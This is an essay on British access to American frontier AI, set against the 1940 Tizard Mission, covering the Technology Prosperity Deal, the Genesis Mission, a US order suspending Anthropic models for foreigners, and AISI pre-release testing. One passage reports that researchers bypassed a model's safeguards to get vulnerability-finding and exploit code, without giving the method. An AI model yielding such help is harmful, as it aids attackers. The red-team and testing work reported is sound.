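*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 paper, goes further by sketching a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI itself. Allies would take part much as they do in NATO or in AUKUS, the defence technology pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff. Vetting could cover finances, drug habits and sexual preferences, and researchers might need approval before travelling to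 conferences abroad. According to the paper, such rules would probably hinder recruitment and slow the research, and the American government may not want to share advanced AI with anyone. An ally in this project would be closer to the research than under the Hoover plan, but would still need American permission to use the results.

Britain gained a formal place in the American defence industry in 2017, when it joined the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal category that covers the industries of selected allies. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, British policymakers have since focused on AUKUS and direct dealings with Washington. The centre sees an opening for closer work on AI and other advanced weapons technology because the British government has earned Trump's goodwill. Goodwill between leaders has helped Britain before, but Roosevelt's promise of postwar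 atomic collaboration lapsed soon after his death.

### Mandelson's nuclear precedents

Peter Mandelson, British ambassador in Washington from February 2025, made a prominent case for the partnership in speeches and an article that year. He cited the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and the sale of Polaris missiles to Britain. Both are precedents for negotiated cooperation, but they differ from the Tizard Mission in what Britain could claim afterwards.

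British scientists joined the Manhattan Project in large numbers only after the Quebec Agreement had set terms for both countries. The Polaris sale was more like an ordinary contract. In 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain was relying on for the future of its nuclear force. That December Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell Britain Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and the two governments signed a sales agreement in April 1963. Britain paid for the missiles, plus 5 per cent towards their development costs. It built its own submarines and warheads, and assigned the force to NATO except where its supreme national interests were at stake.

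Britain's gift of technology in 1940 gave it no right to the Norden bomb sight or to royalties on the magnetron. With Polaris, Britain obtained a missile it could not afford to develop, under a written agreement that set the price and conditions. A country that wants dependable access to American chips and models is in much the same position as Britain was with Polaris, so that agreement is a better guide than the Tizard Mission to the terms it should seek.

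The Manhattan Project is a more awkward precedent. Cummings points out that people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI rarely seem to know how thoroughly Soviet spies penetrated the original. One of the most damaging, Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. American officials who know this history have a reason to keep an allied project in the United States and control its security themselves.

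The British government dismissed Mandelson on 11 September 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI. A week later the UK and US governments signed the technology agreement he had argued for.

### What Britain offers and what it wants

Britain's main shortage is compute. By a 2025 estimate, Britain had about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States had 75 per cent. Such estimates normally count machines by location rather than by owner, so an American company that builds a data centre in England raises the British share, even though the company decides who uses the chips. Ownership is also concentrated. Technology secretary Liz Kendall said in a 2026 speech, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, that five companies controlled 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier.

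Britain also wants access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and to the people who make them. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, describes sustained access to the leading American laboratories as an important route to British AI sovereignty, by which it means building technology in the national interest. Access alone would not make Britain sovereign in the stricter sense of being able to use and control AI even when a foreign supplier or government objects, because the supplier could withdraw that access.

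In return, Britain can offer researchers, model testing, data and sites. In the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the technology secretary described the country as the world's third-largest AI market and named Google DeepMind, the chip designer Arm and the self-driving company Wayve among its strengths, but warned that it risked falling behind the United States and China. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and the Japanese company SoftBank is Arm's main shareholder. British ministers cannot hand these companies' research to Washington as the Tizard Mission handed over military secrets in 1940. They can train researchers and make Britain an attractive place to work, as Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) recommends. Researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree, so university places and visas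 influence where AI companies can hire.

The British government owns its expertise in testing AI models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Chatham House calls it "the gold standard of governance institutes worldwide". The institute's expertise is Britain's nearest equivalent to the contents of Tizard's box, because the state can share it and the American government has wanted it. The institute's staff still need access to companies' models to keep their knowledge current.

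Britain's data are valuable mainly in medicine. The National Health Service treats almost the whole population, so its records could support research that is harder to do with the scattered records of American hospitals. Britain can also offer sites for data centres. These are less distinctive, since the United States has far more land, but they let American companies serve British and European customers from nearby. Tech Policy Press's *Britain Doesn't Need a $1 Trillion Company* describes Britain as the place where American AI connects to Europe, and calls this arrangement a trade of "autonomy for centrality".

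### The agreement between the testing institutes

The two governments first put their cooperation on AI in writing in April 2024, when Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a memorandum between their AI safety institutes. According to the US Department of Commerce, the institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This was a modest start, since anyone can examine such a model. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the institutes would share research findings and access to models, and transfer expert staff. GZERO Media's *The US, UK forge truce on AI* noted at the time that the governments had not explained exactly how they would cooperate.

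The institutes soon went beyond the promised exercise. In late 2024 they published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, carried out before the models were released. Zelikow and colleagues called the memorandum and the joint work "an important precedent". Both sides contributed staff and methods, and each could check the other's results, so this was a working exchange like the one between the Radiation Laboratory and British radar laboratories during the war. It depended on the companies agreeing to give the testers access.

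### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The UK and US signed the Technology Prosperity Deal at Chequers on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* sets out the AI plans in general terms.

| Subject | What the governments intend | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Give joint research projects computing time through existing national schemes | How much, and for how long |
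| Datasets | Create scientific datasets and develop models in fields such as cancer, rare diseases and fusion | Who controls the data and the resulting models |
| Model evaluation | Work towards best practice in measurement and standards, and understand the most advanced models better | Any right to test a model before release |
| Staff | Exchange staff between the two testing institutes | How many people, and what they may see |

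The compute clause comes closer than any other part of the deal to giving Britain a share of American computing power. It refers to the US National AI Research Resource and the British AI Research Resource, which allocate computing time to scientists. A British cancer researcher working with American colleagues might benefit, but a British company trying to train a frontier model or a ministry seeking guaranteed capacity in a crisis would gain nothing from it.

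Some summaries make the deal sound more generous. *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the transatlantic trade association BritishAmerican Business, lists commitments to develop frontier AI models together and share compute infrastructure. But the models the governments mention are for science, medicine and space exploration. Both governments also say they will promote exports of chips, data centres and models from both countries, which in practice favours the United States because it has much more of all three to sell.

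The evaluation clause continued the work of 2024, so the two countries could keep cooperating in the area where Britain had most to contribute. The emphasis changed, however. The American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the two bodies now had a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation".

None of these plans is legally binding, and the memorandum commits neither government to spend money. Either can withdraw by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. The 1940 exchange was also made without a treaty, but Britain delivered the magnetron within weeks of the delegation's arrival. In 2025 the governments promised to set up a ministerial working group within six months of the memorandum taking effect.

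*US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) credits the deal with securing £31 billion, but American technology firms pledged that money as investment around the time of the visit. The firms will own what they build and charge for its use. A larger total of £150 billion also circulated, of which Tech Policy Press counts only about £40 billion as real, near-term projects, including $30 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google. The rest includes £100 billion that the investment firm Blackstone expects to spend over a decade, and work for the aircraft maker Boeing.

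The governments also tied the memorandum to a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025. Cooperation on technology would take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on trade. The US could therefore hold up joint work on AI over a dispute about taxes or food standards, and according to Fattahi it did so on 16 December 2025.

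## Allied access to American AI in 2026 and the objections to the comparison

### The Technology Prosperity Deal since its suspension

The United States suspended the deal over disputes that had little to do with AI. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and the Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2 per cent of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that talks had restarted, but the two sides could not agree on the tax or the safety rules. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) described the deal as "reportedly, on ice", and in late October Kirkwood called its revival partial. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister on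 20 July, was willing to discuss the tax, though reportedly not to drop it before an international replacement existed.

In these talks the Americans wanted changes to British tax and regulation, whereas in 1940 they wanted the research that Tizard brought. Britain therefore has something to bargain with, but making those changes would reduce its control over technology companies, and greater control is one of the main aims of AI sovereignty.

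Companies have also withdrawn some of the private investment announced with the deal. OpenAI pulled out of its part of the £31 billion package in April. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), Microsoft ended its contract for an AI supercomputer that the British company Nscale planned at Loughton in Essex, where grid delays threatened the project. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) note in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary, that some British data centres face a fifteen-year wait and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America. Even if the deal had gone smoothly, Britain would have struggled to host all the promised machines.

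### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy programme links the department's supercomputers into a platform for research with AI. *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026), published in War on the Rocks on 2 March, compares the order's terms for American companies and for allies. Companies can use Cooperative Research and Development Agreements, an established type of contract that settles who may use a federal laboratory's facilities and who owns the results. For foreign partners, the order has one sentence about exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

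Sofi argues that the autonomous and quantum systems the AUKUS countries want to develop need AI models trained on machines of this size. Allies can build their own machines, rent from commercial cloud companies, or ask for American computing time case by case. There is no procedure for allocating that time or protecting the allies' data. Sofi wants Congress to make the department offer AUKUS allies agreements like those for American companies. Under these agreements, models trained on British sensor data, for example, would stay under British control.

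The article's full title adds that Washington "Locked Allies Out". This overstates the article's evidence, because the order permits collaboration and Sofi cites no allied request that the department refused. But the order's sentence on collaboration gives a British laboratory no way to apply, so the laboratory cannot plan several years of research around it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

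On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new frontier model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it to defend against cyberattacks. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

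The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could do the same, so the method gave attackers little new help. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so other researchers could test them. It also trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 per cent of cases.

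On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 still had to wait to regain access.

Britain had asked for an exemption during the first weekend. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a single anonymous source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that AISI was among the bodies that tested the model's safeguards before release, but Britain still did not get an exemption.

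Many British commentators took the withdrawal as a warning. The lobby group Startup Coalition published *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*, and Holly (2026), in *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, called domestic AI the only solution. The Next Web wrote that hospitals and financial firms had lost tools they had built into their work. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the immediate damage was probably small.

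The precedent was more serious. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* describes the order as the first American export control directive against an AI company. Export specialists doubted that the law covered foreigners' remote use of a model, but Anthropic complied within hours. A court ruling months later would have been little use to a British customer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that allies can lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wishes.

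### Early access for British testers

AISI's position had looked stronger in the spring. Cavanaugh and Singer say it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's first Mythos models. In AISI's tests, the preview version was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI to test. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch (*Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Anthropic could have been acting on its own. But on 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British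 testers until American officials had examined them. An official explained the policy to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The White House reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the restored access covers Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British lobbying had failed in June. It may have succeeded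 in October partly because Britain was now requesting access for one expert institute rather than for a whole country, though the White House did not explain its change of mind.

### Britain's response

The British government had begun to change its approach before the June withdrawal. In her speech of 28 April, Kendall defined AI sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence in areas of national importance and gaining more leverage. She rejected self-sufficiency and said Britain should become "an indispensable partner" in the world's AI industry. This is a more modest and cheaper aim than being able to use AI even when a foreign supplier objects.

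Most of the speech was about British companies. A new £500 million fund called Sovereign AI would invest in them, give them free time on the country's largest supercomputers and speed up visas for the people they hired. Its first investments included Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who had helped build DeepMind. Kendall also promised a plan for AI chips and proposed working more closely with other middle powers such as Canada and Japan. She said Britain remained committed to the Technology Prosperity Deal.

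The national supercomputer plan is meant to give researchers and start-ups computing power inside Britain. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 called for public AI computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. In June 2025 ministers promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Sofi gives 2027 as the target for an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. Hazell, who works at Bristol's supercomputing centre, called the June withdrawal "a warning shot" in *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), and argued that the benefit of new machines would depend on how quickly Britain combined them with chips, talent and policy. Bristol's own Isambard-AI runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. A British machine protects its users from losing access to an American data centre, but Britain would still need American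 chips to replace or expand it.

On 22 September, Burnham announced a defence partnership with the United States on AI. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) describes it as linking a £100 million British taskforce with the AI office of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The two bodies are to speed up the use of AI and autonomous systems that work together, and to help protect infrastructure, airspace and sea lanes. In his speech to the United Nations that evening, Burnham said the countries were still "developing" the partnership and gave no further detail (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Politico's report about British testers appeared two days later, so the announcement had not settled whether Britain could examine the newest models.

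### Can a government hand over what companies own?

In 1940 the British government could give away the magnetron, even though a private company, GEC, had made the version the Tizard Mission took to America, because the Admiralty was paying for magnetron research and the wartime government decided who could see the results. Today private companies own the leading American AI models, so a president could not simply give one to Britain.

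The best reply is that Britain can deal directly with the companies. The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and Anthropic gave the institute early access to Mythos without a treaty requiring it. These arrangements can give Britain much of what it wants from a partnership, including knowledge of what the newest models can do.

Britain still needs a willing company and a White House that does not object. In June the US government showed that it could stop a company from serving foreigners, and in September it appears to have done so with only a request. Tizard, by contrast, had to persuade his own government to share its secrets, which the American government had good reason to accept.

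### Is there a British equivalent of the magnetron?

No single British invention would now help American AI companies as much as the magnetron helped American radar engineers. But the magnetron was less exclusive than is commonly believed, since Bell already held a patent on a similar tube. It was valuable because it worked and solved a problem that American engineers knew they had. A British contribution to AI could be valuable for the same reasons without being secret or unique.

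Britain's closest equivalent to the magnetron is its expertise in testing models. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. But Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He expects Washington to treat its lead in AI increasingly as a security asset. The restoration of access in October is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of his argument, but two months is too short to refute it. AISI needs continued access to new models to keep its expertise current, whereas Bell needed only one sample from Britain to go on making magnetrons.

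Research talent and specialist chips are less secure as national assets. American companies can hire British researchers or buy the firms they work for, as Google did with DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Singer see promise in young chip companies such as Fractile and Olix. Kendall spoke of winning 5 per cent of the world market for AI chips, which would bring in about $50 billion a year by the early 2030s. That share would make Britain indispensable only if its companies made a part that American firms could not easily get elsewhere. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords after the June withdrawal, described the aim as "technologies that no one else can do without", but Britain has yet to produce one on which American AI depends.

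### Invention and production in the same country

The comparison is weakest on the division of labour. In 1940 Britain had a working cavity magnetron, and America had the factories to mass-produce it. American companies now lead much of AI research and control most of the world's compute, so they have less reason to look abroad for either.

Sofi replies that allied research would be worth more if it could use American machines, and that training separate models in each country duplicates effort. The history of radar offers support for this. The Americans had good physicists in 1940, and still gained from Britain's experience of fighting submarines and bombers. British researchers might likewise contribute knowledge of a particular field, such as drug discovery or naval sensors, to a model trained in America. That would be useful, but a much smaller contribution than giving America the central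 component of a new technology.

Chatham House suggests a different route because it expects the economic gains from AI to depend less on which models Britain can use than on whether the country has the electricity, laboratories and factories to turn their output into products. It also wants safe ways to use National Health Service data in AI research. This is sensible advice, and most of it would still apply if Britain never got a special partnership with the United States.

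### A common enemy

It was rational for Britain to give away its secrets in 1940 because it was fighting for survival, and they would have been worth little after a defeat. Neither country now faces a comparable emergency over AI, so each has more reason to protect its commercial and military advantages.

The United States was neutral when Tizard arrived, however, so the exchange did not require both countries to be at war. The two countries also share adversaries today. Britain is one of 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs, according to *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Hostile states can use AI to attack both countries' computer networks, and a flaw that British testers find in an American model may matter as much to American users.

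Shared danger is a good reason to cooperate on defence against cyberattacks. It is a weaker reason to expect general access to American AI, since the June order applied to British officials as it did to other foreigners. During the Second World War, the United States restricted the atomic information it shared with Britain, even though they were fighting the same enemy. The two governments also disagree about how to deal with the danger. Trump told a United Nations meeting that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI, hours before Burnham promised the same meeting that he would seek global AI standards through the G20.

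### Leverage after a gift

A country that gives without conditions cannot later threaten to withhold what it gave, as Britain found when it asked for the Norden bomb sight. Tizard accepted that risk to save time. Britain is under less pressure now and can offer some of its AI expertise as a continuing service, on terms the two sides renew.

Cavanaugh and Singer recommend building up British companies and AISI partly so that Britain has "something to offer the United States and China in return for their capabilities". Offering advanced chips to China would anger Washington, and Britain could lose the access it was trying to secure, even though having a second possible buyer would in theory let it refuse a bad offer.

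AISI gives Britain only limited leverage, because carrying out a threat to stop testing American models would harm Britain too. AISI's experts would learn less about the newest systems, and British ministers would know less about the risks. Chip companies could provide more leverage, but they are private businesses and would resist losing American customers to help the government in a negotiation.

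Chatham House puts more emphasis on reducing the harm that an American refusal could do. It recommends that Britain have enough computing capacity on its own soil to run AI for essential services, rather than compete with the United States or China in building data centres. Any surplus would go to start-ups, universities and shared projects with other medium-sized powers. Chatham House still considers the relationship with the United States important, but thinks that a strategy based on closeness to Washington alone makes less and less sense. This complements the Carnegie argument, since Britain can hold out for better terms only if it can cope while the Americans refuse.

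Britain would also need models to run on its own machines. AISI has found that two recent models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. No American order could switch off copies already running in Britain. But both models come from Chinese developers, so British agencies would have to decide whether to trust them with sensitive work.
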